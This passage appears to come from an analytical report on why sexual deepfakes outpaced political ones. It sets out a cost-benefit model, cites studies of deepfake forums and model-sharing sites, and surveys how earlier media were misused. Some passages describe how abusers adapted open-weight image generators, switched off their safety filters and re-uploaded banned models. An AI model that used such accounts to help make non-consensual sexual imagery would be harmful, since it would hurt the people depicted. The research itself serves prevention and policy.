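People need not do this sum consciously. A boy who fakes a picture of a classmate probably acts on impulse, and the model assumes only that people do something more often when it becomes easier or safer. Because the gain is hard to observe, one can explain any behaviour afterwards by assuming a large enough gain. The model is therefore informative only where there is separate evidence about demand, effort, expense, risk and alternatives.

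### What each kind of fake has to achieve

A sexual fake can do harm even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. A man who wants the picture for himself needs no audience, and one who wants to humiliate a classmate only needs other students to see it. Neither has to wait for an event such as an election.

Anyone can be the target of a sexual deepfake. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found that since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported students using AI to make sexual images of classmates, with at least 600 victims. Almost everyone knows somebody they could target, so there are many possible offenders even if very few people would do it.

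People also wanted sexual fakes before AI tools were available. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an adult message board where people were asking strangers to make them from photographs with ordinary editing software. Ordinary pornography doesn't meet this demand because it doesn't show the person in the photograph.

Swinging an election with a faked speech is harder than harming someone with a sexual deepfake. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that fake political statements are wrong because they damage democratic institutions and people's knowledge. Most of that damage requires an audience that believes the fake. The forger therefore has to convince many voters, close enough to the vote that nobody can correct the story in time. Journalists, fact-checkers and the candidate's own staff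 all have reasons to expose the fake, whereas a schoolgirl targeted by a sexual deepfake may have only her parents and a website's complaint form to help her.

The review of 78 cases from 2024 found that forgers also have cheap ways to deceive people without AI. Putting a false caption on real footage, for example, costs nothing.

Sexual fakes of women in politics are both sexual and political misuse, but they can do harm even if nobody believes them, so in this model they behave like other sexual fakes. They were a small part of the forum's content, where 43 of the 1,942 people who appeared most often in videos were political figures.

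### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

| Invented units | Sexual fake of an acquaintance | Fake speech by a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if it works | 50 | 10,000 |
| Chance that it works | 100% | 2% |
| Expected gain | 50 | 200 |
| Cost | 2 | 100 |
| Expected penalty | 5 | 50 |
| Net gain | 43 | 50 |
| Alternative without AI | 10 | 130 |

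The fake speech has the larger net gain, but the forger doesn't make it because a mislabelled clip would gain them more. Suppose the clip has a 1.5% chance of working, which gives an expected gain of 150. The expected penalty is only 10, since its maker can claim an honest mistake. Subtracting that and another 10 for spreading the clip leaves a net gain of 130.

Under these assumptions, a propagandist cares more about whether people believe the fake than about what it costs. If 60 of the 100 units of cost went to making the fake and AI made that part free, the net gain would rise to 110, still below 130. But if a more convincing fake raised the chance of success from 2% to 3%, the net gain would be 150 and the forger would switch.

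Whether someone makes the sexual fake depends on its cost. If skilled editing cost 60 units, the maker's net gain would be −15 and he wouldn't do it. At a cost of 2, his net gain is 43. The alternative, worth 10, might be a crude cut-and-paste picture or a rumour.

The same fall in cost also brings in more people. Suppose 2,000 people would gain from making a sexual fake, with gains spread evenly from 0 to 100 units, and each faces a penalty of 5 and could gain 10 by doing something else instead. If a fake costs 60 to make, only the 500 people who would gain more than 75 go ahead. If it costs 2, the threshold drops to 17 and 1,660 people go ahead, more than three times as many, although nobody's wishes have changed. A similar fall in cost adds far fewer political forgers, because few people stand to gain much from swinging an election.

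The model also explains the growth of the one kind of political deepfake that did spread quickly, attack adverts from known sponsors. These adverts don't need to pass as genuine footage, and AI made them cheaper than hiring actors and a film crew, so American campaigns bought many more of them in 2026.

### What buyers wanted and paid

The forum study gives some independent evidence about the gain. In late 2023 the researchers collected the forum's public pages and found 42,986 sexual deepfake videos of about 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. Of the people shown most often, 95.3% were women.

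Members could also commission videos, and the researchers found 830 threads in which someone offered to pay for one. They looked for motives in a random sample of 263. In 23.7%, the buyer explicitly linked the request to sexual pleasure. A few buyers wanted to humble or control the woman, for example because they thought she had a big ego. In 7%, the buyer presented the commission as a service to the community, and some described the makers as artists. Most buyers gave no clear reason, so the percentages cover only motives that people were willing to state in public.

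Few threads mentioned money. The 58 posts found with prices ranged from $1 to $1,500 and averaged $87.50. Moderators warned buyers that anything under about $50 would be of poor quality, though at least one of them also sold videos and so had a financial reason to say this. Most haggling took place in private, so the true average could be different.

Even so, a buyer who accepts such a price for a video he knows is fake must value the video at more than that. The price is the closest available thing to a direct measure of his gain, which doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. Over 90% of the 707 buyers made only one public request, which is consistent with wanting a video of one particular person, although some may have arranged later purchases privately.

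The forum's rules allowed deepfakes only of celebrities. But 271 of the 1,942 people the researchers looked up fell far below its thresholds for fame, and the researchers found no online presence for 29. One buyer asked for a video of a woman he described as his partner. He later thanked the seller for making it from a few photographs and delivering it within a week.

### How the cost fell

Making a convincing video for the forum was hard, so people paid others to do it. The forum's guides recommended collecting between 3,000 and 15,000 pictures of the target's face, and about half of the threads in the sections on sexual deepfake videos were about technical problems.

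Image generators removed much of this work. Users can adapt an open-weight generator to reliably draw one person, then share the adapted version. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 adapted models labelled as depicting a celebrity on one sharing site. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Some makers needed only 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised results in 15 minutes. People who downloaded a finished model needed no photographs.

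Hawkins and colleagues also checked about 2,100 models of real people on two sites by hand and found that 96% depicted women. Some of the "celebrities" were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These figures measure how easily people could get the tools, not how many sexual images they made. One download can produce thousands of pictures or none. Only 14.5% of the models on the first site had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had an explicitly sexual tag. The site prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so model makers had a reason to leave such tags off. Still, some users surely wanted ordinary portraits.

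A study of paid requests on the same site supports this caution. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025. It found 323 for real people, of whom 289 were women, but classed only 24 of the 323 as sexual. Buyers could disguise what they wanted, and a model made from innocent pictures may still produce sexual ones. Even so, it would be wrong to count all 15 million downloads as sexual abuse.

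Money wasn't the makers' main motive. According to Hawkins and colleagues, tips for all the celebrity models totaled roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model. In the data Ghosh and colleagues collected, requests for adult content of any kind paid about $6 on average. Because makers depend so little on payment, it is hard to stop them by cutting off payments.

Apps then made the process simple enough for people with no technical knowledge. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, reports prices as low as 2,000 won for an image and 13,000 won (about $10) for a video. The video price is about a ninth of the forum's average, although a quick app video is cruder than a commissioned one. One chat room involved in the abuse had more than 220,000 participants.

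### Did a few open-weight models cause the surge?

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) blames a small number of developers. It argues that most of the abuse since 2022 came from image models they trained on web data containing pornography and released with open weights and few safeguards.

Kamachee and colleagues begin their history in April 2022, when OpenAI released an image generator that it kept on its own servers. OpenAI had filtered sexual images out of the training data, and it blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names. They know of no evidence that people used it to fake intimate images of individuals on a large scale. That August, another company released a comparable model with open weights. Its training data included pornography, and users could simply switch off its safety filter. Within months, online communities were sharing versions adapted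 for sexual images.

In November 2022 the same company released a successor trained on data from which it had filtered adult content, which created something close to an experiment. Kamachee and colleagues searched the largest sharing site for sexual images made with each version and got at least 179,345 hits for the older model and 128 for the newer one, a ratio of about 1,400 to 1.

That 1,400-fold difference exaggerates the effect of filtering, because far fewer people used the newer model for anything. The site had 0.49 sexual adapted versions for every non-sexual one with the old model and 0.20 with the new, which suggests that filtering cut that ratio by more than half. But some users said they had abandoned the new model because it couldn't make sexual content, so the true effect is probably larger.

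Kamachee and colleagues think the same thing is now happening with video. They compared ten families of open-weight video generators in late 2025. One family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos they could attribute on the sharing site, but also for 91% of the other videos, so the 94% mostly reflects its popularity. Their Reddit data is better evidence, because the same family accounted for 40% of search hits in sexual communities and only 16% in ordinary ones. Its developer said it had filtered the training data, so such claims don't guarantee much. Kamachee and colleagues counted sexual content in general because they could not ethically search for abusive content, and the two may not follow the same pattern.

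Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are useful even though anyone can still download the old ones, because small obstacles put off many people, especially the teenagers who commit much of this abuse. They cite research on piracy which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. In the worked example above, raising the cost from 2 to 20 would reduce the number of offenders by 360, from 1,660 to 1,300.

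This account explains the size of the surge better than it explains why sexual and political misuse diverged. Propagandists could download the same open-weight models, and most of them kept using cheap fakes. Only the pornographic training data favored sexual misuse over political misuse. Demand was already growing before the first of these image models came out, with public requests on the deepfake forum rising since 2021, a year earlier. The account also doesn't cover Grok, which Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge ran on its owner's servers.

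### Users, websites and payments

A rival view puts more weight on the people who misuse the models and on the services that help them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) mapped these services from more than 100 sources and found 11 kinds of technology in five roles.

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training data, AI models, and the apps and websites through which people use them |
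| Distribution | Sites and messaging services where people post the images |
| Discovery | Online communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores |
| Infrastructure | Sites that host code and models, and services such as web hosting |
| Payment | Card companies and other payment processors |

Most of these services make misuse easier by helping people find tools, learn to use them or share the results. App stores reached many people. Ding and colleagues cite a January 2026 count by the Tech Transparency Project, which found 102 listings in Apple's and Google's app stores for apps that could undress people in photographs. Users had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times, though some may have wanted other features. Nobody outside the companies knows which AI models such apps run on, so Kamachee and colleagues can't show how much of the apps' output came from the open-weight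 models they blame.

Medeiros and colleagues studied how people learn, using software to label what each of 282,154 comments did on an anonymous message board between June and November 2025. Of 17,702 requests for images, only 62 got a reply that the software counted as a response. Most people who asked for a free fake seem to have got nothing, at least in public, unlike the paying customers of the deepfake forum.

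Some people learned to make fakes themselves. Among the board's few named users, 71 began as commenters or in another role and later posted images. Of these, 40 had first exchanged messages with someone who taught others. This doesn't prove that teaching caused the change, since keen learners may have sought out teachers, but it does show that a downloadable model was not enough for many people.

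### Have bans and laws raised the penalty?

In the model, a law works by raising the expected penalty. Many members of the message board seemed to know about the new laws but were unconcerned. Some said they shared the more extreme images in private groups because they believed the law didn't cover them.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied the effects of a sudden increase in pressure. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a week later the large deepfake forum closed after a company it depended on withdrew its service. The researchers tracked three other sites until the end of September. They compared sections for sexual fakes with a combination of other pornographic sections, which they used to estimate what would have happened without these events.

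Activity increased on all three. One site had about 737 more posts a week than expected, another about 103 more in its section for AI-made images, and a request board about 3,294 more. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the request board, 86.1% asked for sexual fakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private people, such as girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates.

The closure and the law came too close together for the study to separate their effects. The simplest explanation is that the forum's users moved elsewhere. On the first site, the rise began in March, before either event. The researchers think users may have been anticipating the law or the enforcement of British rules. The study ended long before platforms' duty to remove reported images took effect in May 2026. It shows that the prospect of a penalty didn't reduce activity on these sites, but not what consistent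 enforcement would do.

A supplier's ban also had mixed results. In May 2025 the large sharing site removed models of real people, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them elsewhere. Medeiros and colleagues saw discussion of such resources rise on the message board in July and August, but the two-month gap makes the link to the ban uncertain. Such bans probably make access harder for casual users without stopping committed ones. Lawmakers have rarely targeted suppliers, and only 5 of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed explicitly target technology companies.

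### Where fraud fits

Fraud, like political misuse, depends on deception. But a thief needs to deceive only one person, such as the branch manager who sent $35 million in 2020. The thief also chooses the moment and can demand an answer before the victim checks with anyone.

Fraudsters also have a strong alternative that doesn't need AI. In another invented example, a scam call with a cloned voice brings in 5,000 units if it works, which happens 1% of the time, for an expected gain of 50. Finding a recording and making the clone costs 8, and the expected penalty is 2, which leaves 40. A caller who pretends to be a crying relative without a clone succeeds 0.8% of the time, for an expected gain of 40. After costs of 3 and the same penalty, he is left with 35. The clone is worth using, but it adds only 5 units, whereas AI added 33 to the sexual fake. This would explain why deepfake fraud arrived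 much as experts predicted but, as far as anyone can tell, makes up a small part of all fraud.

A deepfake helps thieves more when the victim is wary, as the Arup employee was. But few companies let one person send $25 million, which limits how often a gang can repeat such a theft.

Chatbots could help fraudsters more than deepfake clones do, by letting the same gangs reach many more victims. Deepfake sexual abuse, by contrast, grew because many more people could commit it.

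## How were earlier media technologies misused?

Deepfakes began as pornography, which seems to confirm the popular view that pornography comes first on every new medium. Historians give that view some support, but their evidence is mostly about sales to willing adult customers, which are not misuse in themselves, even if some of the performers were exploited. For deepfakes, it matters more whether people used earlier media mainly to abuse others sexually, to cheat them or to mislead the public. The answer and the quality of the evidence vary by medium.

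| Medium | What people feared | Misuse on record | Quality of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography, from the 1840s | Lost trust in pictures, ruined reputations | Obscene prints, fraudulent ghost portraits, political composites | Vivid cases, no counts |
| Radio | Harm to children's nerves, propaganda | Propaganda, including incitement to genocide | Good on broadcasts, weaker on their effects |
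| Telephone and email | Intrusion into the home | Fraud, nuisance, obscene calls | Many complaints, many more victims who never complain |
| Home video | Violent films, illegal copying | Little beyond the pornography trade | Some sales figures, almost nothing on abuse |
| Digital photo editing | The end of photographic evidence | Altered news pictures, faked sexual pictures of private women | Scandals, no counts |
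| The early web | Children seeing pornography | Trade in CSAM | Poor at first, then large counts that are hard to interpret |
| Camera phones and webcams | Covert filming | Covert filming, NCII, sextortion | Police figures and surveys, the best of the seven |

### Photography

Obscene photographs appeared almost as soon as photographs did, according to American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* (2025), which summarises research by the historian Jonathan Coopersmith. One London pornographer caught in 1874 had 130,000 of them. That total doesn't show how many different pictures there were, how many women appeared in them or whether the women had agreed to the sale.

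People also used photography to deceive from early on. William Mumler, an American photographer, exposed the same plate more than once to make portraits that seemed to show a ghost beside the sitter, and many people believed in them. After Mumler's trial in 1869, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Almost 150 years before the word "deepfake" existed, its writer imagined a fake picture of the famous preacher Henry Ward Beecher in the arms of a woman, and worried about private reputations and future historians.

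In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) quotes that article and retells much of this history from *Faking It*, a book by the curator Mia Fineman. Two years after Mumler's trial, the Paris portrait photographer Eugène Appert made a series of pictures showing atrocities by the Commune, the revolutionary government that the French army had just crushed. Appert photographed the real streets, posed actors separately, replaced the actors' heads with those of Commune members and retouched the joins. Each picture carried a date and the names of the people in it. The series sold widely as prints and postcards. Nobody knows how many buyers believed the pictures, but a historian in the 1930s took them for real photographs of staged events.

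Altered pictures were common long before deepfakes. Exhibitions in the 1850s included retouched photographs, and photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep them out. In 1884 one writer on newspaper photography claimed that every picture was altered to some degree before it was printed. Film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles of the 1898 Spanish-American War. In the 1920s the New York Evening Graphic printed composite pictures of current scandals, many of them sexualised pictures of women. Habgood-Coote regards these as forerunners of pornographic deepfakes.

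Newspaper composites resembled deepfakes as pictures, but fewer people could make them. A newspaper needed skilled staff to build each one, and its victims knew whom to sue. An anonymous person with a grudge against a neighbour could not make one unless they had the darkroom skills to do it.

Newspapers eventually reduced photo manipulation without any new technology. In the 1880s reporters commonly invented details to add colour to a story, and "fake" was a neutral word for the practice. By the late 1890s they had begun to see themselves as a profession committed to facts, and they used the word as an insult. News photographers later adopted the same commitment, and by the 1930s manipulated photographs were much rarer in newspapers. The change took decades, and it happened among people who had jobs and reputations to lose.

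All of this evidence comes from pictures that somebody published, sold, seized or collected. If people pasted acquaintances' heads onto obscene prints, hardly any of those pictures would have reached a museum. Fineman's book accompanied a museum exhibition sponsored partly by Adobe, which makes Photoshop and has an interest in showing that photographers have always altered pictures. The book's examples are real, but a curator chooses striking ones, so they cannot show what share of all photographs were fakes.

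### Radio, the telephone and email

Radio is the clearest counterexample to the idea that sexual misuse comes first. Americans owned 6,000 sets in 1922 and 44 million by 1940, and adults worried about radio's effect on children. Mary Preston, a paediatrician, studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their listening to a chronic alcoholic's drinking.

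*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) uses this episode to describe a pattern that has repeated with comic books, television, video games and social media. People become alarmed about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians gain publicity by sharing the alarm, and leave it to scientists to find the answer. The scientists lack a theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start again with the same simple questions. Before they have a useful answer, a newer technology arrives and the alarm moves to it, so people stop asking about the old fear before evidence has settled it.

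The worst recorded misuses of radio were political. In Germany, the Nazi government took control of broadcasting in 1933 and promoted a cheap receiver so that more households would hear its message. In Rwanda in 1994, the station RTLM encouraged its listeners to kill Tutsi, and a United Nations tribunal later convicted one of its founders of inciting genocide. Recordings and transcripts show what such stations broadcast, but it is much harder to show how many people acted because of them, since officials and neighbours were urging the same things in person. Still, nobody has attributed harm on this scale to a political deepfake.

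Radio suited propaganda because a few people could speak to millions, most of whom could not answer. Governments could seize the transmitters, but ordinary people with private grudges had no access to them. Radio also carried only sound, so it could not be used to spread nude images of private individuals.

Parents were once uneasy about the telephone, according to the head of an American child study association, who in 1935 listed it with films, cars and cheap paperbacks among the inventions that had invaded the home. A phone sex trade did develop later, but its callers were willing customers. In 1982 the Federal Communications Commission ended the phone company's monopoly on recorded messages, and firms began to sell erotic recordings and then live conversation. By 1996 about 1.5% of international calls were pornographic and the business was worth $2 billion a year, according to American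 Heritage.

Sexual abuse by telephone mostly took the form of obscene calls, a familiar nuisance to women for decades. Fraud caused more recorded damage, and it spread to email. In the FBI's figures for 2025, losses to business email compromise alone were more than three times the losses in all AI-linked complaints. There are no comparable records of obscene calls, so the evidence that fraud and nuisance were the chief misuses is strong for financial losses but weaker for harm to people.

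### Home video

In the 1970s and 1980s, British newspapers campaigned against violent "video nasties", and American film studios fought home taping as far as the Supreme Court. People's fears about home video in this period had little to do with sexual abuse.

Coopersmith found that pornography helped to create the home video market. Sexually explicit tapes reached American shops in 1977, a year before ordinary Hollywood films, and over the next few years they made up more than half of all recorded tapes sold. According to Digital Trends, the journalist Patchen Barss found that fewer than 1% of American households owned a video recorder in 1979, and that buyers of pornography, who were willing to pay high prices, kept the manufacturers going. Barss also rejects the popular story that pornography decided the contest between VHS and Betamax. A Betamax tape held only an hour, which was too short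 for ordinary films too.

By the mid-1980s, explicit videotapes had fallen to under a quarter of sales. Sexual services also declined in importance on Minitel, a pre-web French information network that people used through home terminals. They made up between a third and a half of its early traffic, but more people later used the network for other things. *Pornography, videotape and the Internet* (Coopersmith, 2000) attributes this pattern to early customers accepting high prices in return for easier access and greater privacy, and to other buyers following as prices fell.

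The trade in pornography probably grew even as its share of the home video market fell, because the market as a whole grew enormously in those years. For example, if explicit tapes fell from 50% to 25% of a market that had grown tenfold, shops would be selling five times as many of them.

There is almost no evidence on how people used camcorders for abuse. A camcorder let a couple film themselves without sending the film to a laboratory, where a technician might have looked at it. It also let a man film a woman secretly, or keep a tape after she left him and show it to his friends. Copying a tape took two machines and the tape's full running time, so such a recording would usually have spread slowly and left no trace. Schaefer (2002), in *Gauging a Revolution*, calls even the history of commercial pornographic film "fragmentary, frequently unreliable". Private tapes made or shown without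 consent are even harder to study, and their absence from the histories is not evidence that they were rare.

### Digital photo editing

Warnings about editing software closely resemble those about deepfakes. In 1985 the cover of the Whole Earth Review showed a digitally altered picture of a flying saucer and carried the line "the end of photography as evidence of anything". In 1990, the year Adobe released Photoshop, Newsweek suggested that China's leaders, who had tried to stop photographers from exposing their lies about the Beijing massacre, would not need to worry about photographers in the future.

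Westling told Congress in 2019 that these fears had not come true. Jokes about botched edits taught people that pictures could be altered. Scandals such as Time magazine's darkened cover photograph of O.J. Simpson in 1994 embarrassed publishers, who adopted codes of ethics. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times dismissed a war photographer who had merged two pictures from Iraq into one. Westling's best example of a failed fake is an altered picture that appeared to show a survivor of the Parkland school shooting tearing up the American constitution. People liked or shared it about 5,000 times before it was exposed, while a single tweet exposing it drew more than 350,000 likes and shares.

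That is one picture, and an advocate arguing against new laws chose it. Its target was already famous enough for reporters to defend her. Westling acknowledged that manipulated pictures had caused harm but did not count it. The examples are almost all about the press.

Habgood-Coote argues that trust in recordings survived because viewers never relied on the camera alone. They also relied on photographers, editors and publishers to follow rules and punish those who broke them, just as someone reading a thermometer relies on the people who built and maintained it. Fakes weaken this system, but people had been breaking the rules since the 1840s without destroying it. Some philosophers instead think that a photograph or video lets us see an event for ourselves. On that view, convincing fakes would reduce every recording to a claim by whoever made it, and we would lose our best check on liars.

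The argument works well for newspapers but badly for anonymous accounts, which have no editor to fire them. It also rests partly on the claim that convincing deepfakes needed many pictures of the target, powerful computers and skilled labour, which was reasonable in 2023 but is now out of date. Habgood-Coote has still been right so far on the main point. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, which makes the same case, notes that the collapse of knowledge that seemed imminent in 2018 has not happened. Studies of recent elections have found little to contradict this.

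Editing software made it much easier to fake sexual pictures of private people, a misuse that neither the forecasters of the 1980s and 1990s nor Westling said much about. Noelle Martin's harassers and the strangers who took requests on message boards were faking such pictures before image generators existed. No hotline or statistical office counted them as a separate kind of abuse at the time, so their number is unknown. People who say that society adapted to Photoshop are judging by the harm that newspapers reported.

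### The early web and the Rimm study

A count can also make sexual material look far more common than it is, as happened during the panic over pornography on the early internet. On 3 July 1995 Time magazine published a cover story called "Cyberporn". It relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, that a student-edited law journal at Georgetown University had accepted. Time reported that the study had surveyed 917,410 pictures, descriptions, stories and film clips, and that 83.5% of the pictures in certain parts of Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, were pornographic.

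Most of the 917,410 items came from private "adult" bulletin boards, which people dialled directly and which weren't part of the internet. According to Associated Press' *Internet Porn Survey Debated* (1995), customers of these boards had to prove that they were over 18 and pay for what they downloaded. The 83.5% figure referred only to Usenet groups set up for storing pictures. Senator Charles Grassley nonetheless told the Senate that 83.5% of 900,000 images, "all on the Internet", were pornographic.

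Within days of the story, Rosenberg (1995), in *Talking Back to Time*, combined the figures. Pornographic picture files were about 3% of Usenet messages, and Usenet carried 11.5% of internet traffic, so multiplying the two gives about 0.35% of all traffic. Rimm objected that a picture takes far more space than a text message and calculated 2.5%, which implies that the pornographic groups carried about 22% of Usenet's data.

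| Share of | Pornographic part |
|---|---|
| Pictures in the Usenet groups that stored pictures | 83.5% |
| All Usenet messages | about 3% |
| All internet traffic, by size of file | 2.5% |
| All internet traffic, by number of messages | about 0.35% |
| Websites that Rimm examined (9 of 11,576) | 0.08% |

All five figures are in the study or follow from it, and the largest is about a thousand times the smallest. Mike Godwin, a lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, compared the method to surveying Times Square's adult bookshops and applying the results to an ordinary bookshop chain, according to R Street Institute's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power*. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University posted a detailed critique online, and Rimm answered it there.

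The 2019 census of deepfakes has a similar weakness, but pornography is still the largest category after correcting for it. Once Rimm's 83.5% figure is corrected, by contrast, pornography makes up only a small part of the internet.

Philip Elmer-DeWitt, who wrote the cover story, first defended it and called the critics "picky". He soon admitted that he should have distinguished more clearly between the bulletin boards and the internet. He had cut the sentence that made this distinction because he needed to lose 50 lines and thought it was clunky. In *Finding Marty Rimm* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2015), he calls the story by far the worst of his 35 years at the company.

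The study's effect on the law is harder to judge. Grassley entered it in the Congressional Record, and Ralph Reed of the Christian Coalition cited it when campaigning for restrictions. But the Senate had attached its version of the Communications Decency Act to a larger bill in June 1995, before the cover story came out, so Time's article probably strengthened a campaign that was already succeeding. Congress passed the Act in 1996, outlawing "indecent" material that children could reach online, and the Supreme Court struck down those provisions in 1997.

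In 1995, politicians worried mostly about what children might see and less about the people in the pictures, who turned out to suffer the more serious abuse.

### CSAM before and after the internet

Before the internet, people who wanted CSAM had to buy magazines and films, often by post, or exchange pictures with someone they trusted. Some publishers sold it openly in the 1970s. The United States outlawed the commercial trade late in that decade, and its Justice Department later said that investigators had almost eliminated trafficking within the country by the mid-1980s. That is the government's assessment of its own success, and it does not cover images that people made and kept to themselves.

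The internet removed most of the obstacles. A collector no longer needed a dealer, a postal address or a personal contact, and copies were free. Researchers noticed the change but couldn't yet measure it. *The History of Child Pornography on the Internet* (Casanova, Solursh and colleagues, 2022), written around 2000 and later reposted on a college website, describes "a veritable explosion" of pornographic material of all kinds. The researchers found this material with search engines, which can show that it is easy to find, but not how much of it there is or how fast it is growing.

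The longest American series comes from NCMEC's tipline, which received a few thousand reports in 1998, its first year, and 18.4 million in 2018. These counts don't measure abuse directly. Few people had heard of the tipline in 1998, while by 2018 large companies were scanning uploads automatically and reporting every copy of a known picture. The number of people online had also risen. Casanova and colleagues estimated that the internet had nearly 37 million computers in July 1998 and was growing by 40–50% a year, which would make it 29 to 58 times as large in a decade.

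Even so, duplicates and better scanning can't explain the whole increase. If they accounted for 99 of every 100 reports in 2018, about 184,000 would remain, more than 35 times the number in 1998. There is strong evidence that far more CSAM came into circulation after the internet arrived, though nobody knows how much more. The evidence that more children were abused is weaker, because one picture can circulate for decades and reports don't show whether it depicts a new victim or is an old file.

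### Camera phones and webcams

People foresaw the main abuse of camera phones. The phones spread in the early 2000s, and within a few years gyms and schools banned them for fear of secret pictures in changing rooms. Manufacturers in South Korea agreed to add a shutter sound so that nobody could take a picture silently.

Illegal filming spread in South Korea despite efforts to prevent it. Prosecutors handled 585 cases in 2008 and 6,615 in 2017, when these made up about a fifth of all sex crime cases. Police attention, new laws and victims' willingness to come forward all affect such figures, and cheap hidden cameras contributed as well as phones. But an elevenfold rise within a decade is hard to attribute to better reporting alone.

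Ordinary cameras have probably produced more victims of NCII than AI has. In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, the share of adults who said someone had shared a nude or sexual image of them was several times the share who have reported AI fakes, although the first figure includes some altered pictures. The survey can't show how much of this abuse is new, because nobody asked the same questions before people carried cameras everywhere.

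Webcams also made it easier to commit sextortion, a form of blackmail in which someone threatens to publish a victim's sexual images unless the victim pays, sends more images or obeys some other demand. In 2013 American prosecutors charged a Californian student who had taken over young women's computers, photographed them through their webcams and demanded more pictures. One victim was that year's Miss Teen USA.

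Later offenders tricked victims into undressing on camera instead of hacking. Many now demand money, mostly from teenage boys. NCMEC received 10,731 reports of financially motivated sextortion in 2022 and 26,718 in 2023. This abuse belongs partly under sex and partly under fraud, because the criminals are often strangers in another country who work in groups, as fraudsters do, but rely on the victim's shame about a sexual picture.

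### Which patterns hold?

In every case with usable evidence, people committed image-based sexual abuse on a large scale when they could make images in private and copy them easily. Camera phones, webcams and the online trade in CSAM fit this pattern, and editing software appears to as well. Radio offered neither privacy nor pictures and shows no comparable abuse. Photography in the 19th century was slow and needed skill, and home video was private but slow to copy, so both should have led to less abuse, but hardly anyone looked for it at the time.

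This pattern is less well tested than it seems. The four cases that best support it all come from the last 30 years and involve the internet, so they are closer to one long episode than to four independent ones. They also don't show which condition matters most. Private production, for example, may matter little without a network for reaching an audience.

The kind of misuse also depends on who can send messages and how many people they reach. Radio let a few broadcasters reach millions of listeners, and its worst abusers were governments and political movements. The telephone and email let a stranger contact thousands of people one at a time, which suits fraud. The web and the camera phone allow both broadcasting and individual contact, and they also let someone harm a person they know in front of that person's friends.

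Private abuse also tends to go uncounted until long after it becomes common. Historians can still study Appert's postcards and the Evening Graphic's composites because their makers wanted an audience. There is no estimate of how many people were harmed by secret home videotapes or doctored photographs in the 1990s. An early record of mostly political or commercial fakes is therefore poor evidence that those were the main misuse.

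Pornography does not always come first in a new medium. It roughly did in home video and Minitel, but not in radio or email. Coopersmith chose to study technologies in which pornography had played a part, so those examples can't show how common the pattern is. Early pornographic use is also weak evidence of abuse, since buying a video recorder to watch explicit tapes harmed nobody. Pornography's share of sales falls as a medium matures, but this does not mean that sexual uses fade. In South Korea, cases of illegal filming kept rising after camera phones had become common.

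People also predicted in 1869, 1985 and 1990 that fakes would end trust in recordings, and they were wrong each time. But newspapers took decades to make faking disreputable, even though they could dismiss offenders. A medium without employers or editors might recover more slowly, or need some other remedy.

Public alarm about a new technology sometimes identifies the right harm. Campaigners against camera phones were right about covert filming, and many people in the 1930s rightly feared radio propaganda, even as others worried about crime serials. Orben shows that alarm follows a similar course whatever the technology. Alarm alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the danger is real. Orben also describes a dilemma named for the technology scholar David Collingridge, that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do. By the time the evidence is good, people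 and businesses depend on the technology, and controlling it becomes slow and expensive. In 2004, lawmakers could have acted on camera phones only by guessing at the harm. They had good figures by 2017, but by then most adults in rich countries carried one.

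## Which way of forecasting would have done better?

A forecaster in 2018 could have ranked sexual abuse as the top misuse by looking at what people were already doing with deepfakes. Many people who published warnings instead asked how bad things could get, so they wrote mostly about elections and national security. Forecasters could have followed at least five simple rules that year, including these two. Testing all five on older technologies gives only weak evidence of how far to trust them. Anyone choosing rules today already knows how deepfakes turned out, and only four of the older technologies left good enough records for the test.

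### Five rules applied to deepfakes

- Worst case: rank misuses by how much damage the worst plausible one would do.
- New ability: rank them by what people can do with the technology that they could not do before.
- First users: expect later users to misuse the technology as the first ones did.
- Existing crime: expect people to go on committing the crimes they already commit, with a new tool.
- Gain over the alternative: estimate how much more a misuser would get from the technology than from the best method they already have.

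Ranking threats by their worst case puts a forged video that swings an election or starts a war at the top. Senator Ben Sasse, who introduced an early bill against malicious deepfakes, warned that they might even set off military conflicts. Evidence hardly affects this ranking. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* reported no credible evidence that deepfakes had influenced the 2018 midterms, but warned that the consequences in a later election could be extreme. An election with no sign of deepfake influence is a reason to think a disaster less likely, but the ranking depends only on how bad the disaster would be.

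The new-ability rule doesn't settle the matter, because it applies to both fake speeches and fake sex videos. In 2018 it had recently become easy to make convincing video of people doing either, even if they had never been filmed doing it.

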